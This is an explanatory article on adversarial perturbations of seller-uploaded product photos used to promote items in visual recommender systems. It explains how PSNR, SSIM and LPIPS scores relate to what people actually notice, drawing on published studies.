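# Do Adversarially Altered Product Images Look Unchanged, and Do They Still Shift Recommendations?

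## How product images enter a recommender, and why small changes can matter

A recommender system is software that predicts how much each user will like each item in a catalogue and shows the user the items with the highest predictions. It learns mainly from behaviour such as purchases, clicks and reviews. A visual recommender also uses features that a neural network computes from the items' photos. This makes sense for clothes and shoes, because people choose them partly by how they look.

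Someone who knows enough about an image-processing neural network can calculate a small change to an image that greatly alters the network's output while leaving the picture looking much the same. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation and first studied it in image classifiers, where it turns a correct label into a wrong one. In an online shop, the same technique might move a product up people's recommendation lists using a photo that nobody would think to question.

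### From a seller's upload to a ranked list

Product photos often come from sellers, and catalogues can run to millions of items. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) noted that companies such as Amazon let sellers upload their own pictures. The seller, who gains most from a high ranking, therefore controls one of the inputs used to produce it.

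The platform passes the photo through a feature extractor, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. In the common design that Cohen and colleagues described, this network is an existing image classifier that was not trained to make recommendations. The developers remove its final step, which outputs a label such as "sandal", and keep the numbers from the layer just before. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) used the classifier ResNet50, which produces 2,048 numbers per photo. No single number has an obvious meaning, but together they describe the picture well enough for the classifier's final step to tell a sandal from a running shoe.

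The recommender then combines these features with what it has learned from users' behaviour, computes a score for each user and item, and sorts the items by score. VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking), which He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, introduced, does this with one formula:

$$\hat{x}_{u,i} = \underbrace{\alpha + \beta_u + \beta_i + \gamma_u \cdot \gamma_i}_{\text{does not depend on the photo}} + \underbrace{\theta_u \cdot (\mathbf{E} f_i) + \beta' \cdot f_i}_{\text{depends on the photo}}$$

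Here $\hat{x}_{u,i}$ is the predicted score of item $i$ for user $u$, and the terms on the right are:

- $\alpha$, a constant, and $\beta_u$, the user's general tendency to score things high or low. Both are the same for every item on one user's list, so neither affects the order.
- $\beta_i$, the item's general appeal, which the model learns from behaviour.
- $\gamma_u \cdot \gamma_i$, the match between the user's tastes and the item's properties. The model learns a short list of numbers for each from past behaviour, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
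- $\theta_u \cdot (\mathbf{E} f_i)$, the match between the user's visual taste and the item's look. The features of the photo are $f_i$ (4,096 numbers in the original model, which used an older extractor). The matrix $\mathbf{E}$ condenses them to perhaps 20 visual dimensions, and $\theta_u$ records how much this user cares about each.
- $\beta' \cdot f_i$, what users in general think of the look.

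Only $f_i$ comes from the photo. If the model is already trained and someone swaps the picture, the first four terms stay where they are and the last two move. Writing $\Delta f_i$ for the change in the features, the change in score is

$$\Delta \hat{x}_{u,i} = (\mathbf{E}^T \theta_u + \beta') \cdot \Delta f_i$$

The $\beta'$ part is the same for every user but the $\theta_u$ part varies, so one altered photo can raise the sandal's score for one user and lower it for another. Cohen and colleagues saw this when they tried to promote an item to a whole population. Steps that raised the item's score for one target user lowered it for many others.

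The score depends more on the photo in some recommender designs than in others. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) tested VBPR alongside DVBPR, in which the extractor and the recommender are trained together. DVBPR computes its score by multiplying the user's numbers by the numbers from the photo, so the photo is the model's only information about the item.

### New items depend most on their photo

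When a sandal first goes on sale, nobody has bought or reviewed it, so the model has no data from which to estimate $\beta_i$ or $\gamma_i$. The behavioural terms therefore help little in predicting who would want it. Recommender researchers call this the cold-start problem. The two visual terms work for a new item as well as for an old one, because the photo is available from the start.

He and McAuley measured the benefit of images with AUC, the chance that a model ranks an item the user chose, but that was held out of training, above an item the user did not choose. Random ranking gives 0.5. For women's clothing on Amazon, a comparable model without images scored 0.70 over all items but only 0.53 on new items, meaning those with fewer than five recorded interactions. VBPR scored 0.78 over all items and 0.68 on new ones. On Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where most listings are one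 of a kind, images raised the score for new items from 0.52 to 0.76. Images helped less for mobile phones and accessories, where the score for new items rose from 0.53 to 0.61. New items made up around 60% of the test items in the two Amazon clothing sets and 80% on Tradesy.

The feature that makes images useful also makes a new listing an attacker's best opportunity. Liu and Larson pointed out that a platform could stop merchants from changing a photo once an item has gathered some history, but it can hardly refuse the first photo. Their experiments therefore focused on new items. For each user, a recommender that did not use images picked 1,000 candidates based on past behaviour, the researchers added one new item, and a visual recommender ranked them all.

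### The budget and three ways to spend it

An attacker who wants a photo to look the same must limit the changes, usually by setting a maximum amount that any single pixel value may change. This maximum is called the budget and written ε. A colour image stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, the attacker may change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the range.

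Papers often write ε on another scale, which can mislead a quick reader. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used 0.007 for a photo classifier and 0.25 for handwritten digits. The first corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and the second is about 64 steps out of 255. In work on recommenders, Anelli and colleagues used budgets of 4 and 8, while Liu and Larson mostly used 32. Liu and Larson accepted that such changes can become visible, arguing that no large platform can inspect every photo by hand.

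Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the slope of the model's error: does the error rise or fall if this value goes up slightly, and how steeply? FGSM ignores the steepness and keeps only the direction. Every value with a nonzero slope then moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the error, all in one step:

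$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

where $x$ is the image and $L$ is the error. An attacker with a particular wrong label in mind moves instead so as to reduce the error for that label. For a purely linear model this single step is the most damaging change the budget allows. For a deep network it is a cheap approximation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of one. After each step, the attacker brings any pixel value outside the budget back within it and recomputes the gradient at the new image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final errors clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better within the same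 budget. Anelli and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of ε/6 each.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe an attack that searches for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants, rather than working within a fixed limit on the change. It minimises the sum of the size of the change and a penalty that stays above zero until the classifier gives that label. A constant sets the balance between the two, and the attacker tries different values to find the smallest one that still works. The resulting changes can be so slight that rounding to whole pixel values makes some of them fail, so Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding. In one extreme case, they fooled a photo classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

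### A new label is not a new rank

All three methods come from research on making classifiers assign the wrong label, whereas a seller wants a product to be recommended more often. Anelli and colleagues imagined a competitor who wants to promote sandals. In their data on men's fashion from Amazon, running shoes appeared in recommendations more than four times as often as sandals. The competitor therefore alters the sandal photos until the classifier labels them running shoes, hoping that the sandals will then be recommended more often too.

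The recommender receives a photo's features but not its label, and a photo can change label without its features moving very far. A high success rate against a classifier is therefore weak evidence about an attack's effect on rankings. With an unprotected extractor, the Carlini-Wagner attack gave 89% of the sandal photos the intended label, but the sandals' share of the top 20 places in VBPR fell by about 6%. Anelli and colleagues retrained the recommender on the altered photos, so a shift this small may only reflect the difference between two training runs. PGD with a budget of 8 succeeded on all the photos, and the sandals' share rose to about two and a half times its original level. The feature loss, which is the mean squared difference between a photo's features before and after the change, was more than six times as large for PGD. This is consistent with the design of the Carlini-Wagner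 attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces the intended label.

An attacker can also target the ranking directly by changing the pixels to raise the recommender's own score, rather than to change the classifier's error. Cohen and colleagues did this, as did Liu and Larson in one of their attacks.

How feasible an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs. These terms can be ambiguous here because a visual recommender has two parts, and the attacker may know only one. Cohen and colleagues called their main attack black-box because the recommender's parameters were hidden, but they assumed the attacker knows the feature extractor, since platforms often use one that anybody can download. The attacker uploads slightly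 different versions of the photo, watches the item's score or rank, and works out which change in the features helps. In their standard setting, pushing one item to one user took 640 image uploads. Anelli and colleagues also assumed full knowledge of the extractor, plus the ability to replace photos on the shop's servers. Liu and Larson described three levels of knowledge: an insider has the recommender's learned numbers for every user, an expert has only the extractor, and a merchant knows only which products sell well. The merchant's attack visibly adds a popular product to the picture, so it is not an adversarial perturbation.

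### How tiny changes add up

Even a change of 3% per pixel value could affect a ranking. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that an image has a great many pixel values, and the attacker can change them all so that their small effects add up.

An illustration with invented slopes shows the size of the effect. Suppose the extractor takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Put the values on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that each affects the sandal's score with a slope of 0.001, some upward and some downward. Now move every value by 8/255 in whichever direction helps:

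$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

If the directions are random instead, most of the pushes cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The budget is the same in both cases, but the effect differs by a factor of about 388. VBPR's training procedure converts a difference in score into a probability that the user prefers one item to the other. If two items start with equal scores, a shift of 4.7 raises that probability from 50% to about 99%, while a shift of 0.012 raises it only to 50.3%. A recommender's tolerance of ordinary image noise is therefore very weak evidence of whether it tolerates a calculated change of the same size.

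The 4.7 is a linear estimate and probably overstates what a one-step attacker can achieve, because it assumes that the slopes at the original photo still hold after the photo has changed. Mądry and colleagues found that as the permitted change grew, the most effective perturbations aligned less with the original gradient, and that the error levelled off after a few steps of PGD. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more bends in a network's response along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. But when Carlini and Wagner followed the straight path from an original image to its altered version, the classifier's raw output for the target label rose almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9, on small images). The two findings are compatible, since a response with many slight bends can still be nearly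 linear. The bends still matter in practice. If the extractor responded linearly, repeating the FGSM step should gain little, but on the sandal photos PGD produced 3.7 times the feature loss of FGSM at the same budget of 8.

Another limit is that a pixel value already at 255 cannot go up, and Cohen and colleagues noted that most of their product photos had a solid white background. If 60% of the values in the illustration were pure white, and half of those needed to rise, the estimate would drop from 4.7 to about 3.3.

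A budget does not determine how far an item will move or whether a shopper will notice the change. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. This also applies to newer scores such as LPIPS, which compares images by their neural-network features. One also can't infer a change's effect on recommendations from how visible it is. Cohen and colleagues also tried replacing an item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, which anyone comparing the two pictures would spot. The items climbed thousands of places on average but still almost never reached the top of anyone's list. Anyone who claims that an altered photo looks unchanged and still works therefore needs separate evidence that people don't see the change and that the recommendations move.

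## Pixel distance and structural similarity

The cheapest evidence that an altered photo looks like the original is a number calculated from the two image files. The usual first step is to subtract one image from the other, value by value. A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels gives 150,528 differences, written $d_1, \dots, d_n$ below, and researchers mostly summarise them in one of three ways:

$$L_0 = \text{number of } d_i \neq 0, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |d_i|$$

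$L_0$ counts how many values changed, regardless of the size of each change. Some papers count pixels instead, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once. $L_2$ is straight-line distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, so the budget ε is a cap on $L_\infty$. $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ belong to the family of $L_p$ distances, which have the general formula $L_p = (\sum_i |d_i|^p)^{1/p}$. A higher p gives more weight to the biggest changes. Papers usually include $L_0$ in this family too.

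Engineers who work on image compression tend to use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). A higher value means a closer match, and halving every difference adds about 6 dB. Since MSE is $L_2$ squared divided by n, PSNR and $L_2$ always rank two altered versions of one photo in the same order. PSNR is easier to compare across photos because, unlike $L_2$, it doesn't grow with image size.

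A perturbation budget of ε sets a minimum PSNR. In the worst case, every pixel value changes by ε, so the MSE is ε² and the PSNR is $20 \log_{10}(255/\varepsilon)$.

| Budget ε | Lowest possible PSNR | Largest possible $L_2$ (224 × 224 colour photo) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 1,552 |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 3,104 |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 6,208 |
| 32 | 18.0 dB | 12,415 |

If a paper caps ε at 8, reporting a PSNR above 31 dB adds very little information, because the cap already guarantees a PSNR close to that. An FGSM image comes close to the largest change the cap allows, so ε nearly determines its PSNR. PSNR is more informative for PGD, which can change many pixel values by less than the limit.

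### Where distance and visibility part ways

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a portrait of Einstein to make six versions with nearly the same MSE, between 306 and 313 (about 23 dB). The six differed obviously in quality, and included a slightly brighter version, a noisy one, a blurred one, and one with heavy JPEG compression. Shifting the portrait slightly to one side gave an MSE of about 870, nearly three times as high, with a negligible loss of quality.

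An Lp distance depends only on the sizes of the pixel differences between two images. It stays the same if someone shuffles the pixels of both images in the same way, flips the sign of some differences, or adds the same differences to another photo. Any of these can greatly change how the result looks.

Moving a product by one pixel can produce large pixel distances, though few shoppers would notice the change. Suppose a 224 × 224 photo shows a black phone on a white background, drawn as a plain rectangle 100 pixels tall. Moving the phone one pixel to the right turns one column of 100 pixels from black to white and another from white to black, and nothing else changes. $L_\infty$ is then 255, the maximum. $L_2$ is about 6,250 and PSNR is 24.0 dB, roughly the same as if every value in the photo had changed by 16. Only $L_0$ is small, at 0.4% of the values.

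Faint noise on a white background may be visible even when the PSNR is high. Suppose an attacker with ε = 4 tries to raise half the values in a pure white area and lower the other half. Values can't go above 255, so half stay there and the rest drop to 251. The MSE in that area is 8 and the PSNR is 39 dB, which suggests the noise would be hard to see. But when Wang and Bovik spread noise evenly over a photo, it looked severe on the face and other smooth areas and was negligible in patterned ones. A plain white background has no pattern to hide the noise, but people are less sensitive to a given change in bright areas, so only a test with viewers could settle whether this noise is visible.

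### The SSIM formula, with a patch worked by hand

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) to deal with this problem. They reasoned that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene, so a score should compare local patterns and treat overall brightness and contrast separately. For a small patch of the original, $a$, and the same patch of the altered image, $b$:

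$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1}}_{\text{brightness}} \times \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}}_{\text{contrast}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{ab} + C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b + C_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

- $\mu$ is the patch's average value. The brightness term is 1 if the averages match.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the values in the patch vary. The contrast term is 1 if both patches vary equally.
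- $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high if the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The structure term is close to a correlation coefficient and can be negative.
- The constants prevent division by zero. The standard choices are $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$, $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$ and $C_3 = C_2/2$.

In the standard version, each patch is 11 × 11 pixels, and pixels near the centre count more. The program slides the patch across the photo and averages the results.

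For example, suppose noise changes a flat light grey patch of four equally weighted values from (240, 240, 240, 240) to (248, 232, 248, 232). Both averages are 240, so the brightness term is 1. The variance is 0 in the original and 64 in the altered patch, so the contrast term is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5) = 0.478. The covariance and $\sigma_a\sigma_b$ are both 0, so the structure term is $C_3/C_3 = 1$ and SSIM is 0.478.

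The next table adds two patches with exactly the same MSE of 64.

| Change | Original | Altered | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on a flat area | 240, 240, 240, 240 | 248, 232, 248, 232 | 1 | 0.478 | 1 | 0.478 |
| Brightening a flat area | 240, 240, 240, 240 | 248, 248, 248, 248 | 0.9995 | 1 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| Noise on an edge | 60, 60, 140, 140 | 68, 52, 148, 132 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

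When the average doesn't change, the formula reduces to something simple:

$$1 - \mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

SSIM is then squared error divided by how much the pixels in the patch vary. Noise therefore tends to count for more on a plain background than on woven leather, as it should.

### What SSIM gets wrong

Wang and colleagues built SSIM to predict image quality, and a change can be easy to see without making a photo worse. In one of their examples, a photo of a boat with its contrast stretched scored 0.917, although they remarked that the difference from the original was easy to discern. A high SSIM is therefore stronger evidence that an altered photo still looks good than that people can't see the change.

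*Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows pairs of plain colours that differ visibly but have a structural similarity (SSIM) score of about 0.99, although people often take a score of 0.99 or more to mean that two images are indistinguishable. SSIM programs also commonly convert a photo to grey first. Blue makes up only about 11% of the grey value, so a change of 32 in blue alone changes the grey value by less than 4. This is a serious gap when measuring adversarial perturbations, because they usually change the three colours separately.

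The brightness term also penalizes tiny differences between very dark shades too heavily. By the formula, pure white against a white two levels darker scores 0.99997, while pure black against a black two levels lighter scores 0.62, though hardly anyone could see either difference. SSIM can also penalize fine patterns far too heavily. In another of the paper's examples, two copies of a photo carried opposite checkerboards of plus and minus 6 levels, and many parts scored below zero even though the researchers saw little or no difference. They relied on their own judgement on one monitor rather than a user study, but the finding applies directly to the flat patch above. Whether a shopper would see the noise that scored 0.478 depends on how large the pixels are on the screen. Small shifts also lower the score too much. The Einstein portrait scored only 0.40 when moved sideways, below the noisy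 and blurred versions.

### What people noticed at equal distances

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested whether a small distance between two images guarantees that they look alike. If people label an altered image differently from the original, the two can't look the same. The paper reports three online studies, one for each distance measure, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three sets: unaltered images, adversarial images made to fool only a classifier, or images at a similar distance made to mislead people too.

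| Distance | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool a classifier | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Handwritten digits | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$ | 32 × 32 photos | 6 (pixel values from 0 to 1) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$ | 32 × 32 photos | 0.1 (about 26 levels) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last three columns give the share of correct labels. For digits, a team member edited the images by hand, and changing a few well-placed pixels was enough to turn one digit into another. For photos, the researchers steered the attack towards high SSIM in one set and low SSIM in the other, so the gap between 89% and 57% at the same $L_2$ is decent evidence that SSIM measures something pixel distance doesn't. But Sharif and colleagues also found cases where SSIM fails. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the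 original, while the original with some added noise scored 0.87.

I would not carry these percentages over to product photos.

An $L_2$ limit of 6 on these thumbnails allows a typical change of about 28 levels per value, far above the 4 and 8 that Anelli and colleagues used. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower limits might prevent people from being misled. Labelling is also a lenient test, since someone can see that a photo is speckled and still label it a frog.

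Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, came closer to measuring visibility by testing how strong a change had to be before people noticed it. Participants saw a photo of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299 × 299 pixels and pressed a key to strengthen the change until the photo first looked different. The study tested ten kinds of change, including FGSM and PGD noise. It recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

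The just-noticeable versions of a photo lay at different Lp distances from it, so these distances didn't match perception. For the macaw, the median $L_2$ was about 1,049 for PGD noise and about 4,402 for a change that moved every value towards mid-grey by the same amount. In terms of PSNR, people noticed the PGD noise at about 42 dB and the shift towards grey only at about 29.5 dB.

Two changes with the same Lp distance can differ in how noticeable they are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photo, either scattered at random or around the eyes. If each value moves by the same amount, every Lp distance is the same for both patterns. However, the median participant noticed the scattered change when the values moved by 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. SSIM didn't fit participants' choices well either. $L_3$ came closest of the measures they tried, but it still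 varied considerably.

The FGSM result for the panda photo is the most relevant to common budgets. The median $L_1$ distance (the sum of all the changes) was 1,068,581 over 268,203 values, or about 4 levels per value, so about half of these participants had noticed the noise by the time it reached ε = 4. They knew a change was coming and could go back to the original, which a shopper can't do, and the sample was only three animal photos. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a budget of 4 or 8 as proof that a change is imperceptible.

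Sen and colleagues also measured how far each just-noticeable change moved an image classifier's features. For the macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for PGD noise and 1.8 for scattered red values. An attacker can thus move the features a long way before people notice, as an attack on a visual recommender requires. The result is also a reason to be cautious about scores based on network features, such as LPIPS, although LPIPS is fitted to human judgements and this distance was not.

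### What to report

A claim about image difference should give the perturbation budget on the 0 to 255 scale and the largest change measured in the finished file. For PSNR and SSIM, the median and the worst photo are more useful than an average alone, because a single photo is enough for a seller to succeed or for a moderator to notice the alteration. Averaging SSIM within a photo also hides local damage. If noise covers a tenth of the photo and SSIM there is 0.478, but the rest is untouched, the whole photo scores 0.948. Reporting the lowest local SSIM would reveal the damage.

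Image size matters because an attack may run on a 224 × 224 copy while the shop displays a larger photo. It also affects SSIM itself. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared widely used SSIM programs and found that only some shrink large images before scoring. The shape of the patch also varies. Shrinking can erase fine noise. For example, averaging the four values of the noisy grey patch gives 240 again, a perfect match. Papers should therefore include the program's name, its settings, and whether the images were scored in colour or grey.

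Scores measured on a PNG may not hold for the photo shoppers receive if the shop serves it as a JPEG. PNG preserves every pixel value, but saving as JPEG changes the values again, which can push some pixels past the allowed change and remove part of the perturbation. It is safest to compare the altered photo as the shop would serve it with the original saved at the same size and with the same JPEG settings.

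## How LPIPS scores the difference between two images

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, whereas pixel distances and SSIM compare pixel values. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* after finding that features from ordinary image classifiers predict people's judgements of similarity better than SSIM does, even though the classifiers weren't trained for this. A score of 0 means no measured difference, and a higher score means a larger one. Some papers on altered product photos cite a low LPIPS score as evidence that shoppers wouldn't notice the change.

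### From two images to one number

The network is usually the classifier AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. Each layer divides the image into a grid and computes a list of numbers at every position. Each number measures how strongly one pattern is present there, and the numbers for one pattern across the grid form a channel. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later layers to larger shapes. A visual recommender usually uses only the features from just before the classifier's final step, whereas LPIPS uses several layers and retains where in the photo each feature occurs.

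The calculation has six steps:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the features from several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At each position, divide the list of features by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Every list then has length 1.
3. Subtract the altered image's features from the original's.
4. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight.
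5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over all the positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{ij}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. Layer $l$ has a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the normalised list of features at position $(i,j)$, and $w_l$ holds the channel weights. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

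Suppose the network has one layer with two channels and two positions, and the weights are 0.5 and 1.

| | Original | Altered | Original, normalised | Altered, normalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Position 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

At position 1, multiplying the difference by the weights gives (−0.1, 0.2). The squares are 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.05. Position 2 contributes 0, so the LPIPS score, which is the average over the two positions, is 0.025.

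The response at position 2 doubled without affecting the score because normalisation removes the features' overall strength and keeps only their proportions, so a weak response can count as much as a strong one. If the features at position 1 had been (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03), the result would still be 0.05, although the raw difference would be a hundred times smaller. Faint noise on a plain background could therefore add a lot to the score if the network responds only weakly to the clean background.

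The usual software does steps 4 and 5 in a different order. torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, an adaptation of the official program, squares the differences before multiplying them by the weights. With weights of 0.5 and 1, that gives 0.06 at position 1 and a score of 0.03. The two versions match if the software's weights are the squares of the formula's weights, so putting the released weights straight into the published formula gives the wrong score.

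### The human judgements behind the weights

To find good weights, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 64 × 64 pixel patches cropped from photos, called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). They chose small patches partly so that people would compare fine detail rather than the objects in the picture.

The researchers altered the patches with 425 distortions. Most were traditional edits such as noise, blur, colour shifts, JPEG compression and small displacements, applied singly or in pairs. The rest came from 96 neural networks that reconstructed damaged images imperfectly, leaving typical flaws. For testing, they added the output of real programs that enlarge images, sharpen blurred video, create in-between video frames or colour black-and-white photos.

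Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made about 484,000 forced-choice judgements. For each one, they saw an original image patch with two altered versions and picked the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. Two people judged each example in the training set, and five judged each example in the test sets.

The researchers then computed the LPIPS distance from the original to each of the two versions. A small, separate network used the two distances to predict which version people would pick. Training adjusted the channel weights to improve these predictions but left the classifier unchanged. Weights could not fall below zero, because a negative weight would make two images count as more alike when they differed more in that feature. VGG has 1,472 of these weights and AlexNet has 1,152. About half of AlexNet's weights ended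 up at zero, including 80% of those in its first layer.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a same-or-different task, which is closer to a test of visibility. Participants saw the original patch and the altered patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. Three people judged each of 9,600 pairs, and they answered "same" for 27.9% of the altered pairs. Each participant also saw 40 control pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise. People answered "same" for only 70.4% of the controls, so they must have called identical patches different at least 12% of the time.

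Metrics that matched people well on the forced-choice task also tended to give lower scores to the pairs people confused, and performance on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank ordinary distortions by how noticeable they are. The evidence is weaker for adversarial perturbations, because neither task included changes computed to fool a network. Researchers have since attacked LPIPS itself and designed other metrics, such as *LipSim* (2023), to withstand such attacks.

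### How often LPIPS agrees with people

The test score is the share of human judgements that match the metric's choice. If four out of five people pick the first version, a metric that also picks it scores 80%, and one that picks the other scores 20%. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Test images | $L_2$ | SSIM | LPIPS (AlexNet) | People, as published | People, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
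| Traditional distortions | 59.9% | 60.3% | 73.9% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Distortions from neural networks | 77.8% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 80.5% |
| Output of real programs | 60.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| Average of all six test sets | 63.2% | 63.1% | 69.8% | 73.9% | 67.4% |

PSNR does about as well as $L_2$, since both put two altered versions of one image in the same order.

The last column corrects an overestimate in the published figures for people. If a fraction $p$ of the participants picked one version, Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement between people as $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This formula also pairs each person with themselves, which noticeably inflates agreement when each example has only five answers. A split of four to one gives 68%, but only six of the ten pairs of different people agree, which is 60%. After the correction, two different people agreed about 67% of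 the time on average. LPIPS matched a typical person slightly more often than another person did, which is possible because a metric that gives the majority's answer can agree with people more often than an individual does.

Most of LPIPS's advantage comes from the classifier rather than the human data. AlexNet scored 68.9% with every channel weighted equally, and fitting the weights to the human data raised this by less than one percentage point. An untrained network with random parameters scored 64.3%, so training the network on a useful task matters more than its architecture.

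The comparison with SSIM somewhat favors LPIPS. The researchers fitted LPIPS's weights to the same kinds of distortion as in the first two rows, and they noted that SSIM's designers did not intend it for images with shifted or warped content. In *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (2020), Ding, Ma and colleagues tested metrics on TID2013, an older collection in which people rated the quality of whole photos. The VGG version of LPIPS had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, lower than PSNR (0.69) and SSIM (0.73). LPIPS is probably the better guide for small patches with varied distortions, but not in every case.

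### Choices that change the number

LPIPS can give very different results for the same photos depending on which neural network it uses. AlexNet is the default in the official software, but many papers use VGG. appliedAI, a German AI institute, used PGD to alter photos until a VGG classifier got them wrong, changing each color value by at most about 13 levels out of 255. For comparison, it added the perturbations made for some photos to others, most of which the classifier still labeled correctly. To match the LPIPS scores of the second set, the scores of the first would have to move by an average of 0.181 when LPIPS used VGG, but only 0.005 when it used AlexNet. With VGG, the scores mostly reflected the perturbation's disruption of that particular network.

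Zhang and colleagues fitted channel weights on top of a fixed classifier. They also tried fine-tuning the whole network on the human judgements and training it from scratch. The official software comes in two versions, 0.0 and 0.1, and in its guide, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, they ask users to say which one they used.

In *Assessing Perceptual and Recommendation Mutation of Adversarially-Poisoned Visual Recommenders*, Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a VGG network for LPIPS because they considered it the closest match to human judgement under attack-like conditions. The choice is reasonable, since fine-tuning raised VGG's agreement with people on traditional distortions from 76.0% to 79.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although it brought no gain on the output of real programs. But the fine-tuned network's values are on a different scale from those of the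 standard release. *CLPIPS* (2026) refitted LPIPS to people's rankings of AI-generated images, on the grounds that existing metrics still fall short on specific tasks.

The official LPIPS program expects pixel values between −1 and 1, but many image programs store them between 0 and 1. A change of 8 levels is 0.063 on the first scale and 0.031 on the second, so forgetting to convert the values halves every difference that reaches the network. *FreeTimeGS++* (2026), a paper on reconstructing moving 3D scenes, reports that a widely used evaluation program in that field has this error. The resulting LPIPS scores are consistently too low, even when PSNR and SSIM are correct. *NerfBaselines* (2024) also found that its LPIPS values differed from published ones because of input ranges.

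The error is easy to make because default settings differ between libraries. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* expects values from −1 to 1 unless the user changes a setting, while IQA-PyTorch's *lpips arch* by default expects values from 0 to 1 and converts them. Using values from 0 to 1 where −1 to 1 is expected makes the change look smaller, which is especially problematic when claiming that the change is invisible.

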